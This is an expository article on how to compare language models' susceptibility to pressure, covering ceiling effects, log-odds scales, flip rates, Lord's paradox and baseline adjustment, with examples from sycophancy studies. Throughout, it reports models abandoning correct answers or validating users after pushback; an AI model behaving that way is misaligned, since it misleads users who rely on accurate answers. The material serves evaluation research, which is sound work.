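# Comparing how far AI models shift under pressure: real differences in disposition and ceiling effects

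## How a bounded scale can imitate a difference between models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often change an answer when something in the conversation pushes against it. For example, a model that has named Canberra as the capital of Australia may switch to Sydney after the user objects. To find out which models do this most, evaluators usually run each model twice on the same set of questions, or items. In the baseline run, the model answers the items with nothing added. In the second run, the evaluator adds pressure, meaning anything intended to change the model's answers, such as an objection, a stated opinion or an instruction. The evaluator then ranks the models by the difference between their two scores.

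A model can get between 0% and 100% of the items right, and models rarely start with the same score. So two models that react to an objection in the same way can show very different changes in score, and a model that reacts more strongly than another can show a smaller change. A ranking based on these changes may therefore reflect the limits of the scale rather than a difference in the models' dispositions.

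Researchers make the comparison under several names. Sycophancy is the tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, start from the standard case, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. Steerability is how far an instruction moves a model's behaviour in the intended direction. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares 13 models' replies to 4,950 opinionated prompts, once as a generic assistant and once with a description of a character to play, and scores each reply 1 for agreement with the user, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. Value robustness is how well a model's moral verdicts or stated priorities hold up when someone disputes them. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*,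 gave eleven models 240 short first-person stories, asked for a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" on each, added one line of pushback and asked again.

### Measuring a change

A model's *baseline* is its behaviour on an item when the evaluator applies no pressure. *Raw change* is the score under pressure minus the baseline score, on whatever scale the evaluator reports. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), for instance, uses a test that counts a larger difference in the model's position as stronger "mirroring" of the user.

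Many studies instead report a *flip rate*, the share of items on which the answer changes under pressure. A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) divides by the number of questions the model answered correctly in the first round, which leaves out every case where the user talks the model out of a mistake. Other studies count changes in both directions.

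Nearly all of these scores are proportions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three published benchmarks, for factual answers, opinions and moral dilemmas, each scored from 0 to 1. The top of the scale is its *ceiling* and the bottom is its *floor*. Near either end, a further shift toward that end changes the score less or not at all. *Headroom* is the distance from a model's baseline score to the end that pressure moves it toward. A model that gets 95% of items right has 5 percentage points of headroom for an improvement and 95 for a decline.

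There is another way to write a probability that has no ends. If p is the probability that a model gives the right answer, its *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Even chances correspond to log-odds of 0. From there, equal steps buy less and less probability:

| Log-odds | Probability | Gain over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
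| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

When a question has several options, researchers usually take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two of them, such as the right answer and the wrong answer that the user proposes.

### Three models and one objection

Suppose three models each choose between a right answer and a wrong one, and a user then objects. Model A starts with log-odds of 4 in favour of the right answer, and the objection lowers them by 2, to 2. Model B starts at 1 and also drops by 2, to −1. Model C starts at 4, like A, but drops by 3, to 1.

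| Model | Baseline | Push | Under pressure | Raw change | More probable answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (98.2%) | 2 | 2 (88.1%) | −10 points | right |
| B | 1 (73.1%) | 2 | −1 (26.9%) | −46 points | wrong |
| C | 4 (98.2%) | 3 | 1 (73.1%) | −25 points | right |

The objection moved A and B equally, but B's drop is more than four times A's. Ranking the models by raw change is even more misleading for C, which reacted more strongly than B but looks much steadier.

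A model's *firmness* is how strongly it prefers its own answer at baseline, in log-odds. In the example, firmness is 4 for A and C and 1 for B. The *push* is how far the pressure moves that preference. *Susceptibility*, the disposition that evaluators usually want to rank, is the size of the push that a given pressure produces in a given model. C is more susceptible than A and B, which are equally susceptible. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), a study of 56 models, makes much the same distinction between models that withstand an objection because they strongly preferred the true answer at the start and models that withstand it because the objection moved them little.

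B's 46-point change is real, and it matters to a company that wants to know how often its customers will get a wrong answer after objecting, whatever produced it. The mistake is to infer that B is easier to influence because it changed more. The example also assumes that pressure works by subtraction in log-odds. Real models may not behave this way, and how well the assumption fits them has to be tested.

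### Where the distortion comes from

At least four different things can go wrong between a disposition and a reported change, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the end of the scale limits how large a difference can be. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from eleven models with advice from people. The people accepted the asker's framing of the problem in 60% of cases, so no model could exceed them by more than 40 points, and on average the models exceeded them by 28. The people gave indirect, hedging advice in 21% of cases, which left room for an excess of 79 points, and the models averaged 63. Because the limits differ, we can't safely conclude from these figures that models differ from people less in accepting the asker's framing than in hedging. Differences are also limited at the bottom of the scale. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta,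 Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave up correct multiple-choice answers only 4.7% of the time in one condition, so a change of prompt that made the model steadier could lower that figure by at most 4.7 points.

Compression is subtler because it operates well before the bound. Model A could have fallen 98 points but fell only 10, so it did not run out of room. It started on the flat part of the curve, where a large change in preference produces a small change in probability. A similar pattern appears in the moral stories. Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict 21 times before applying any pressure, then compared stories on which the model's verdicts were divided with those on which all 21 agreed. A mildly worded opposing opinion moved verdicts about 40 percentage points more on the divided stories. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points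 on the ten stories where it was most divided and 25.5 over the whole set. Compression predicts this pattern, but it would also arise if models were more open to persuasion on questions they find unclear, and percentages alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The threshold between a preference and an answer can also distort comparisons. If a model always gives its most probable answer, it flips only when a push is larger than that answer's lead. C loses 25 points of probability without flipping, so its flip rate is the same as A's. Near the threshold, a flip rate can instead exaggerate a small difference. Two models that start at 87% and 89% and receive the same push of 2 end up on opposite sides of 50%, so only one flips. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that caves in 20% of its possible replies will appear never to cave if the evaluator records only the most likely one,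 so they drew 20 replies per item. Yao and colleagues conclude more generally that a model that flips less often may have started with a larger lead.

Finally, noise can change answers without any pressure, because models usually draw their answers at random from a probability distribution. If A answered each question twice independently, its answers would differ in 3.5% of cases. B's would differ in 39%. An evaluator who counted every difference as a flip would find B far more pliable than A even if nobody had objected. Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation with the objection deleted and found that real models stick to an answer already in the conversation more than independent draws would imply. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of changes without an objection reached 26% on the longer arithmetic problems.

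Comparing only a few models adds another kind of noise. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a ceiling effect by correlating how readily models believe statements at baseline with how often they give in under false pressure. The correlation is −0.155, but with only six models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.86 to 0.75, so the data are consistent with a strong relation in either direction.

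A ceiling can come from the test or from the model. Sometimes the test items are so easy that every competent model scores near 100%, and harder items would spread the models out. Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems were too easy for two of the models to be useful in testing them. In other cases, the model really is certain. A model that assigns 99.9% probability to Canberra holds that answer firmly, and adding harder questions to the test won't change that. This certainty helps the model resist objections, so an adjustment that treated the high baseline only as a nuisance would discard real information about the model.

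A real difference between models and a ceiling effect can look identical in a table of scores, so telling them apart takes a further measurement. In Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, an objection that named a specific alternative answer had much less extra effect on Qwen3-4B than on the other models, and they suspected the compressed range was the cause. They then ran the model on free-form questions, where it gave up correct answers 35.6% of the time, so its rate could move in either direction. Naming an alternative raised the rate at which it followed the user by 15 points, compared with 27 for Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. The difference remained when the range changed, which is decent evidence that it comes from the model rather than the scale. A high score can also be unreliable because the sample is small. Even 21 agreeing verdicts out of 21 are compatible, at the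 usual 95% level, with a model that would give the other verdict 13% of the time.

### Gemini at the top and at the bottom

Developers cite sycophancy scores as evidence that a new model is safer, and buyers can use them to choose between models. But *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, notes that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one well-known benchmark, SycEval, and the least on another, ELEPHANT.

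They argue that the two benchmarks measure different behaviours under one name, an explanation that does not involve ceilings. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) counted how often models changed their answers on mathematics and medicine after an objection. ELEPHANT covers emotional validation, indirectness and the acceptance of doubtful premises in personal advice, and for most of its scores Cheng and colleagues subtract the rate among human advisers. It has no run under pressure to compare with a model's own baseline. Experts also disagree about the boundaries of sycophancy. Of the 106 whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings of particular behaviours was only 0.18, where 1 would mean no noise or personal disagreement.

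Gemini scored highest on SycEval and lowest on the first version of ELEPHANT, but the two benchmarks tested different Gemini models. Fanous and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for SycEval. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ELEPHANT, tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini's SycEval score of 62.47% also combines cases where a wrong answer became right (53.22%) with cases where a right answer became wrong (9.25%). Gemini had the lowest rate of the three models tested for changes from right to wrong. In their survey, Ye and colleagues classed a change from wrong to right after pushback as non-sycophantic, so by their definition most of what put Gemini on top was not sycophancy.

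Starting points may still have played some part, because a model with more errors at baseline has more chances to change a wrong answer to a right one and add to its total. But the difference in definitions looks like the better explanation for this pair of benchmarks.

Real differences in disposition remain a plausible explanation for current models. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rates how strongly models validate users who describe personal and work conflicts, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest score and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of the highest. Huang and Zhang found that a fairly confident opposing opinion moved Sonnet 4.6's moral verdicts by only 2.9 points, one of the smallest shifts among the models they tested. A hedged challenge that named no alternative moved them by 15.2 points, the second-largest shift recorded for that challenge. Across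 models, the ranking under stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking under bare challenges. Huang and Zhang tested both kinds of pushback on the same models and stories, with the same baselines, so unequal starting points are unlikely to explain why the rankings differ.

Differences in definition explain less when studies count the same event and still disagree. Some studies have reported that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are more sycophantic than the chat assistants developers make from them, while others have reported that they are less sycophantic. Yao and colleagues attribute part of this conflict to measuring how often models change their answers, because that rate depends on both how much a claim influences a model and how firmly the model held its answer.

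An evaluator who has chosen one behaviour, one kind of pressure and one set of items therefore still has to choose among four main ways to compare A, B and C. The first, raw change, compares the drops directly and ranks B first, then C, then A. The second, baseline adjustment, compares the final scores of models that started with equal scores, which is easy for A and C but requires an assumption for B. The choice between these two methods is the subject of an old statistical dispute, Lord's paradox. The third method divides each change by the headroom. The fourth measures the shift in log-odds, which is largest for C and equal for A and B.

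## Raw change or baseline adjustment: the dispute behind Lord's paradox

Raw change and baseline adjustment can lead to conflicting conclusions from the same data, and statisticians have argued since 1967 about which to trust. That year the psychometrician Frederic Lord published a two-page note about an imaginary university that weighs its students when they arrive in September and again in June, to learn how its dining hall food affects them and whether the effect differs between men and women. *Lord's Paradox Revisited* (Pearl, 2016) reprints most of the note.

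In Lord's example, many students gain or lose weight between September and June, but the average weight stays the same for women and for men. One statistician compares the two average changes, both zero, and sees no sign that the year affected the sexes differently. A second statistician compares men and women who weighed the same in September and finds that the men are heavier, on average, in June.

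Both statisticians' arithmetic is correct. If a man and a woman both weigh 65 kg in September, he is light for a man and she is heavy for a woman. He will probably gain weight and she will probably lose it if people tend to drift back towards the average for their sex, even though neither group changes as a whole. Lord concluded that no statistical procedure "can be counted on to make proper allowances" for pre-existing differences between groups.

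This disagreement is Lord's paradox. It also arises when an evaluator compares two AI models with different baselines. The models correspond to the sexes, the topics to the students, and the run under pressure to the second weighing.

### Where the two answers diverge

The first statistician regresses change on group:

change = constant + d × group

Here *group* is 1 for men and 0 for women, so d is the difference between their average changes. The second statistician uses analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which regresses the later score on both group and baseline:

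later score = constant + b × baseline + g × group

The slope b measures how much of a baseline difference persists *within* a group. If b is 0.6, a man who weighed 10 kg more than another man in September tends to weigh 6 kg more in June. The coefficient g is the average difference in June weight between men and women who weighed the same in September.

The fitted lines pass through each group's averages. Subtracting the women's averages from the men's therefore gives "later gap = b × baseline gap + g", and the two answers are:

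- raw difference: d = later gap − baseline gap
- adjusted difference: g = later gap − b × baseline gap
- disagreement: g − d = (1 − b) × baseline gap

So the methods agree if the groups have no baseline gap or if the slope b is 1. Senn points out in *Being Just about Adjustment* that a single formula, the later gap minus b times the baseline gap, covers all the usual options. Setting b to 0 compares the later scores alone, setting it to 1 gives raw change, and estimating it from the data gives ANCOVA. Raw change is therefore also an adjustment, but the analyst fixes the slope in advance.

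Suppose two AI models, H and L, answer the same questions on a range of topics, first without pressure and then after an objection.

| Model | Baseline | Under pressure | Raw change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| L | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

The raw changes are equal, so d is 0. Suppose b is 0.6, so a topic 10 points above a model's average at baseline is typically only 6 points above its average under pressure. The adjusted difference is 20 − 0.6 × 20 = 8 points in H's favour. On topics where both models start at 70%, the fitted values after the objection are 64% for H and 56% for L, so H loses 6 points and L loses 14.

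H keeps this 8-point advantage at every starting level, yet the two models lose the same amount on average. This is because more of H's topics start at high levels, where the fitted losses are larger for both models.

A slope below 1 is typical of body weights, but not guaranteed for test scores. If an objection lowers the log-odds of every right answer by 2, a question that starts at 90% falls to 55% and one that starts at 95% falls to 72%, so a baseline gap of 5 points grows to 17. Near a ceiling, the slope b can therefore be well above 1, and adjusting for baseline instead of comparing raw changes then helps the model with the *lower* baseline. The relation is also curved, so no straight line fits it well over the whole scale.

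### The case for raw change

Lord came to favour change scores. He later wrote that analysis of covariance "is not going to provide us with a good answer", as quoted in *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (Tennant, Tomova and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026). Shiffrin appeals to common sense in *Lord's Paradox*, a talk abstract, arguing that any scientist who saw the weights would conclude that individuals were fluctuating and neither group was gaining, so a method that credits the heavier group with a larger gain looks absurd.

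*Do not adjust for the baseline value in observational studies*, a short article in a Norwegian medical journal, illustrates the objection with two simulated groups of 200 people. The groups start at average values of 101 and 155, and the true change in both is set to zero. The observed changes were 0.9 and −0.2, but ANCOVA estimated a difference of −4.5 between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.6 to −0.4. By the formula above, a slope of about 0.9 is enough to produce this difference because the baseline gap is so large.

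The statistician Van Breukelen proved in *ANCOVA Versus CHANGE From Baseline in Nonrandomized Studies* (2013) that ANCOVA, which adjusts for baseline, is equivalent to a repeated-measures model in which the groups do not differ at baseline. That assumption is reasonable when researchers form the groups after the baseline measurement, either by tossing a coin or by using the baseline scores. It may be false for groups that already existed, such as two towns. H and L are groups of this kind, and their 20-point baseline gap isn't due to chance in who ended up in which group.

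Raw change also measures the failures that a company's customers encounter. If users object to a thousand answers from each model, H and L each end up with about 100 fewer right answers than they would have without the objections. The 8-point difference doesn't correspond to any extra failures in the company's logs, because it describes how the models would compare if they had the same baseline, and their baselines are different.

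### The case for adjustment

The case for baseline adjustment is strongest in randomised trials, where any baseline gap between the groups is due to chance. Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, describe 52 patients with shoulder pain who received real or sham acupuncture. The patients rated pain and function on a 100-point scale where higher is better, and the acupuncture group started with better scores. Patients who start low generally improve more than those who start high, whatever their treatment, so comparing changes understated the benefit of acupuncture. ANCOVA gave a slope of 0.71 between baseline and follow-up scores and a benefit of 12.7 points. For a patient who started at 50, the predicted follow-up score is 72.2 after real acupuncture and 59.5 after the sham.

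Baseline adjustment also reduces the sample size a study needs. Vickers and Altman describe a trial in which baseline and final scores correlate at 0.6. It would need 85 patients if the analysts compared final scores alone, 68 if they compared change scores, and 54 if they used ANCOVA to adjust for baseline.

Adjustment can work even when groups truly differ at baseline, as Senn (2006) shows in *Change from baseline and analysis of covariance revisited*. His example is a blood-pressure trial that admits only patients with a reading of exactly 95 or 105, in equal numbers. Two thirds of the patients at 95 get the drug, compared with one third of those at 105, so the treated group starts 3.3 points lower on average, by design. Comparing treated and untreated patients at each reading and averaging the two differences gives a fair estimate of the drug's effect. In this design, ANCOVA computes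 exactly that average.

Change scores give the wrong answer here. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the difference between the two kinds of patient shrinks from 10 points to 6 during the trial. The treated group, which started 3.3 points lower than the untreated group, will finish 2 points lower. Comparing change scores then makes it look as if the drug raised blood pressure by 1.3 points.

Senn also works out when each method is unbiased. Raw change is unbiased if the baseline gap would have stayed the same size without a treatment effect, and ANCOVA is unbiased if the gap would have shrunk to b times its original size. Senn thinks the second condition is much easier to satisfy, and challenges readers to design an experiment in which raw change gives a valid causal answer and ANCOVA does not. When groups differ at baseline, he expects ANCOVA to be biased often and raw change to be biased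 almost always.

When these conditions are applied to AI models, the choice between raw change and adjustment depends on what an objection would do to the 20-point gap between H and L if they were equally susceptible. Raw change is the fair comparison if the gap would stay at 20 points, and adjustment is if it would shrink to 12. We can't tell which from the scores in the table, because they show only what happened to two models that may or may not be equally susceptible.

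### Two right answers, or two wrong ones?

Most later writers have looked for a causal question behind the paradox, but they disagree about what follows from it. Holland and Rubin (1982), in *On Lord's Paradox*, separate description from causation. The average changes are equal, and men who start at the same weight as women finish heavier, so both statisticians' statements are true as descriptions. But saying what the diet caused requires knowing what the students would have weighed in June on some other diet, which nobody observed. Different assumptions about those missing weights justify different conclusions. O'Connor (1973), in *Unraveling Lord's Paradox*, had made a similar point about adjustment in general, adding that any one assumption is often hard to defend without random assignment.

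Pearl, a computer scientist known for using diagrams to represent causes, thinks the dispute can be resolved. In the diagram for Lord's example, sex affects September weight, and both affect June weight. September weight is therefore a *mediator*, a step on one of the paths by which sex influences June weight. Both statisticians are right, because they estimate different quantities. The first estimates the total effect of sex on weight gain, through all paths, and the second estimates the direct effect, which leaves out the path through September weight.

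The numbers for H and L fit the same scheme. Being H rather than L directly raises the score under pressure by 8 points. It also raises the baseline by 20 points, but only 60% of that carries over to the score under pressure, so the path through the baseline contributes 12 − 20 = −8 points to the change and cancels the direct effect.

Pearl's answer depends on whether the group affects September weight or September weight affects the group. In another version of the story, the groups are two dining halls with different food, and heavier students tend to choose the second hall. September weight is then a *confounder*, a common cause of the diet and the result, so anyone estimating the effect of the diet has to adjust for it. Pearl considers the first statistician plainly wrong in this version.

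In *Rothamsted Statistics meets Lord's Paradox*, Senn (2018) agrees that the first statistician is unambiguously wrong, but not that the second is unambiguously right. The second uses a slope estimated from students *within* each hall to correct a difference *between* halls, and nothing guarantees that the same slope applies. Also, with only two halls and one diet in each, the effect of the diet can't be separated from other differences between the halls, and the data give no way to estimate its margin of error, however many students live there. With twenty halls, ten per diet, the margin of error could be estimated from the differences among halls on the same diet.

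In a comment under the post, Pearl replies that Senn's position is inconsistent. He argues that if untestable assumptions are not allowed, nobody is unambiguously wrong, and if they are allowed, they can determine who is right. This is a fair point about bias, but it doesn't answer Senn's point about precision, because a margin of error can't be obtained from only two halls, even with a causal diagram.

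How much the problem of precision matters for AI models depends on the claim. If an evaluator only wants to know whether H and L differ on questions like these, asking more questions can give a precise answer, because the two models are themselves the objects of interest. But more questions won't help an evaluator who claims that H is steadier *because* of its longer safety training. For that claim, the models are like Senn's two halls, with only one for each treatment.

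Tennant and colleagues reject the idea that the statisticians are answering different questions. They divide change into a part already determined by the baseline, a random part, and a remainder they call exogenous change. They argue that only exogenous change can be influenced, so a causal question about change must be about exogenous change. Both methods can estimate an effect on it under the right assumptions, but when the assumptions fail, the methods are typically biased in opposite directions. A change score subtracts too much of the baseline, by (1 − b) times its value, which can hide a real effect or reverse its sign. ANCOVA tends to subtract too little, because errors in measuring the baseline make the estimate of b too small.

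They illustrate this with simulated men and women whose weights differ by 12 kg at both weighings, with a true direct effect of sex of 6.0 kg. Change scores put that effect at 0.0 kg. ANCOVA put it at 6.0 kg with a perfectly measured baseline and 7.8 kg with a noisy one. A second simulation added physical activity, which depends on sex and affects both weighings. ANCOVA's estimate was then 2.4 kg with a perfect baseline and 5.3 kg with a noisy one. The noisy baseline gave the more accurate estimate only because two errors partly cancelled.

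Tennant and colleagues' argument is convincing for anyone who wants the direct effect. But calling the change score's answer a bias assumes that the direct effect is the one wanted. Pearl would say that 0.0 kg is the correct total effect on weight gain, and the company counting failures also needs the total effect. On this point Pearl's account seems the better guide for comparing AI models, though Tennant and colleagues warn that the direct effect is difficult to estimate even for those who want it.

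### How noise in the baseline flattens the slope

A noisy baseline can produce an adjusted difference between models that respond identically to pressure. Suppose pressure lowers both models' true scores by exactly 10 points on every topic, so the true slope is 1. The baseline score the evaluator observes includes some luck. An unusually high score probably reflects good luck, which doesn't carry over to the next run. High scores therefore tend to fall by slightly more than 10 points and low scores by slightly less, so the fitted slope is below 1.

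When noise affects only the measurements, the fitted slope equals the true slope multiplied by the share of within-group baseline variance that is real. If 40% of the baseline variance between a model's topics is noise, a true slope of 1 is estimated as 0.6. The adjusted difference of 8 points between H and L would then be entirely an artifact of that noise.

Luck could produce that much noise. If each answer were an independent draw with a 70% chance of being right, scores on a 20-question topic would have a standard deviation of about 10 points from luck alone. If the topics' true scores had a standard deviation of around 12 points, noise would make up roughly 40% of the variance in observed scores. Models that answer most questions the same way every time would show less noise.

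The simulated weights of Tennant and colleagues follow the same pattern. A direct effect of 6 kg and a gap of 12 kg imply a true slope of 0.5. The direct effect was estimated at 7.8 kg, which implies that measurement noise reduced the slope to 0.35. Averaging two measurements of baseline weight lowered the estimate to 7.0 kg.

Eriksson and Häggström (2014), in *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, show how easily adjusting for a noisy baseline can mislead a real study. They simulated children whose arithmetic ability never changed but was higher in those with more of another trait. Half the variance in ability scores among children with the same level of the trait was noise. Adjusting for the first test made the trait appear to predict improvement in more than 98% of 1,000 simulated studies. The false effect was on average half the size of the trait's relation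 to ability, as their formula predicts. They then reanalysed a published study of 105 first-graders, which had concluded that children who place numbers more evenly along a line learn more from arithmetic training, and found that the artifact could account for the whole effect.

Eriksson and Häggström point out that a different process can generate equivalent data. In this process, tests measure ability perfectly and ability really changes, helped by the trait and hurt by high initial ability. The adjusted effect is then genuine, and raw change misses it. Because different processes can produce equivalent data, simulations haven't ended the dispute. Each favours the method whose assumptions its designers built in. The Norwegian article assumed no true change and found that adjustment failed, while Tennant and colleagues assumed a direct effect and found that raw change failed.

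Correcting the slope for noise doesn't avoid the choice between raw change and baseline adjustment either. Van Breukelen's 2013 paper shows that the correction gives ordinary ANCOVA if one assumes the groups don't truly differ at baseline, and raw change if one assumes they do.

Evaluators of AI models can reduce this noise more easily than most researchers, since they can repeat the baseline as often as their budget allows. In the example with 40% noise, averaging ten independent baseline runs would reduce the noise to about 6% of the variance and the false difference from 8 points to 1.25. If b is still well below 1 after that, noise doesn't explain it. Noise also makes differences in raw change between models less certain, but it doesn't favour the model with the higher baseline in the same systematic way.

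### Answers scored right or wrong

Lord's example uses students' weights, which are continuous, but a model's answer to a single question is usually just right or wrong. Van Breukelen (2026), in *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome*, asks whether the paradox still occurs with such binary outcomes. He replaces ANCOVA with logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of the later outcome from the group and the baseline answer. To measure change, he codes each person as −1 if their answer went from yes to no, 0 if it stayed the same and +1 if it went from no to yes, then compares the groups on this score.

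He constructed several datasets with 1,000 people per group. The table gives the estimated group difference in log-odds for four of them.

| How the groups arose and changed | Adjusted for baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Existing groups, equal change in log-odds | 0.693 | 0.000 |
| Existing groups that converge | 0.000 | −0.811 |
| Random assignment, real effect | 0.847 | 1.022 |
| Assignment based on baseline, no effect | 0.000 | −1.694 |

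In the first row, the groups start apart and move by the same amount in log-odds, so an analysis of change correctly finds no difference in movement. But logistic regression estimates that, among people who gave the same baseline answer, one group has twice the odds of a "yes" (e to the power 0.693 is 2). Switching from percentages to log-odds therefore doesn't remove Lord's paradox, and an evaluator must still decide whether to adjust for baseline.

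The last row shows the opposite problem. Treatment had no effect, but people who said "yes" at baseline had a 70% chance of receiving it and the others had a 30% chance. Adjusting for baseline gives the right answer, while comparing raw change gives a badly wrong one. Someone evaluating an AI model could create the same problem by using blunt objections mostly on questions the model got right and gentle ones mostly on questions it got wrong, then comparing how much the answers changed under each kind.

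Van Breukelen also found the paradox in real data. Researchers in the Netherlands randomly assigned primary schools to a group whose children were sent anti-smoking letters or a group whose children were not, but the children in the letter group happened to smoke less at baseline. Five months after baseline, adjusting for baseline showed a significant benefit of the letters (p = 0.031), while comparing raw change did not (p = 0.990). At nine months, adjustment showed no significant effect (p = 0.468), while raw change significantly favored the group without letters (p = 0.025), because the letter group had lost its initial advantage and the two groups now smoked at about the same rate.

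Children in the same school resemble each other, and once Van Breukelen allowed for this, neither of those two results was still significant at the usual 5% level. The contradiction remained for the last interval, from five to nine months. Questions on the same topic resemble each other similarly, so an AI evaluation that treats a thousand related questions as independent can also make a weak disagreement between methods look decisive.

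A yes-or-no baseline also makes adjustment less effective. It puts firm and barely preferred right answers in the same category, so adjusting for it leaves much of the difference in firmness uncorrected. Van Breukelen recommends taking more than one baseline measurement when the two methods conflict. Sampling a model's answers repeatedly would also help, by showing how often it gives the right answer.

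### Randomising the pressure but not the model

Lord's example is hard to interpret largely because the same student can't be observed over the same year on two different diets. AI evaluators can come close to this comparison. They can ask a model the same question in two fresh conversations, one with pressure and one without. They can also save a conversation after the model answers, then continue it once with an objection and once without. In these designs, the baseline is a control condition rather than an earlier measurement.

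For a single model, the evaluator can measure Holland and Rubin's missing quantity, the result under the other condition, apart from sampling noise. The average difference between the two conditions is the causal effect of the pressure on that model's score for those questions. It needs no adjustment, which settles the part of the dispute that concerns a single model. Yao and colleagues keep the items, wordings and order of options identical for every version of a model they test, so any two conditions differ only in the factor under study.

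The control has to match, though. In a two-turn test, comparing the second answer with the first mixes the effect of the objection with whatever a second turn would have changed anyway. Huang and Zhang's replays avoid this by deleting the objection and keeping the rest of the conversation. Change scores also assume that both groups would have changed equally if left alone, which Van Breukelen considers a weak point. The replays make this assumption unnecessary, because an evaluator can measure how much each model changes without the objection and subtract it.

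Comparing two kinds of pressure on one model is almost as straightforward. Both start from the same baseline, so raw change and baseline adjustment should lead to the same conclusion about whether one kind is stronger, as they do in Van Breukelen's randomised example. On the log-odds scale, the two methods estimate slightly different quantities, so they can still give different answers about how much stronger it is. If the evaluator randomly assigns each question to one kind of pressure, adjusting for the question's baseline is usually more precise, for the reasons Vickers and Altman give.

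Comparisons *between* models remain in dispute. Randomly assigning models to conversations wouldn't hold the baseline fixed, because the properties that distinguish H from L also determine how well each model answers without pressure. This is Pearl's mediator case. The evaluator has to choose between the total difference in score change, which raw change gives, and the difference that would remain if the baselines were equal. Randomising the pressure doesn't determine which to use, or show what H would do if its baseline were 60%.

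Adjustment compares the models on topics where they score alike, but those topics may differ in other ways. A score of 70% is low for H but high for L, so H's topics at that score are probably harder. If harder topics also make objections more persuasive, the comparison will make H look more easily swayed than it is.

Pearl describes the same problem in medicine. Among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often than those whose mothers don't. A small baby whose mother doesn't smoke is more likely to be small for some other reason, and those reasons are often more dangerous, so the comparison makes smoking look protective when it isn't.

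Comparing models on the same questions avoids part of this problem. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that handle images as well as text, first scored each of five models on the questions that model had answered correctly without pressure. Those sets differed, so it then compared the models on the 126 questions that all five had got right. Every model was less sycophantic on these shared questions, which are easier, so the matched comparison is weaker evidence about hard ones. Matching also doesn't equalise how firmly each model held its correct answers to begin with.

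Neither side of Lord's paradox set out to question the scale on which change is measured. If each model's rate were the same on every question, H's fall from 80% to 70% would be a drop of 0.54 in log-odds, and L's fall from 60% to 50% a drop of 0.41. H is then the more susceptible model, although raw change makes the two equal and adjustment makes H the less susceptible. If the objection had lowered L's log-odds by 0.54 as well, L would have ended at about 47%, and the gap between the models would have grown from 20 points to 23. Under raw change, equal susceptibility would have kept the gap at 20 points, and under adjustment with a slope of 0.6 it would have reduced the gap to 12.

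That calculation also assumes that equally susceptible models move equally in log-odds. With only H and L, an evaluator can't check this assumption, or learn whether a slope estimated from topics within a model is any guide to differences between models. Testing many models with different baselines would at least show how baseline and change are related across models.

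## Comparing a model with the trend across models

Researchers who test image classifiers, programs that label what a photograph shows, faced a similar problem and had far more models to compare. They wanted to know how well a classifier works under *distribution shift*, a difference between its training data and the data people later use it on, such as photographs from another source. Accuracy usually falls after a shift, by an amount that depends on the classifier's baseline accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared each classifier's accuracy after a shift with the usual accuracy after that shift for classifiers with the same baseline. The paper called the difference *effective robustness*.

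The evaluator first tests a set of reference models on both ordinary and shifted data. Next comes a plot of one accuracy against the other, with both in log-odds because a bounded score can follow a straight line only over part of its range. A line fitted to the points gives an expected result for every baseline:

- expected log-odds after the shift = w × baseline log-odds + b
- effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − expected accuracy after the shift

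The slope w and the intercept b come from the reference models. The evaluator converts the expected log-odds back into a percentage before subtracting, so a model on the line scores zero.

For chatbots, the run under pressure takes the place of the shifted data. Suppose a large set of reference models gives w = 1.2 and b = −0.8. Models H and L, which each lost 10 points in the discussion of Lord's paradox, then come out like this:

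| Model | Baseline | Expected under pressure | Observed | Height above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 80% | 70.3% | 70% | −0.3 points |
| L | 60% | 42.2% | 50% | +7.8 points |

Models that start at 60% typically lose about 18 points, but L lost only 10, so L is steadier than its peers, while H is ordinary. On the same scores, ANCOVA with a slope estimated from topics within each model gave H an advantage of 8 points, whereas a slope estimated across models gives L an advantage of about the same size.

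### What the image classifiers showed

Taori and colleagues objected to the common practice of calling a classifier robust because it scored well on a shifted test. They describe one model whose score falls from 80% to 75% and another whose score falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

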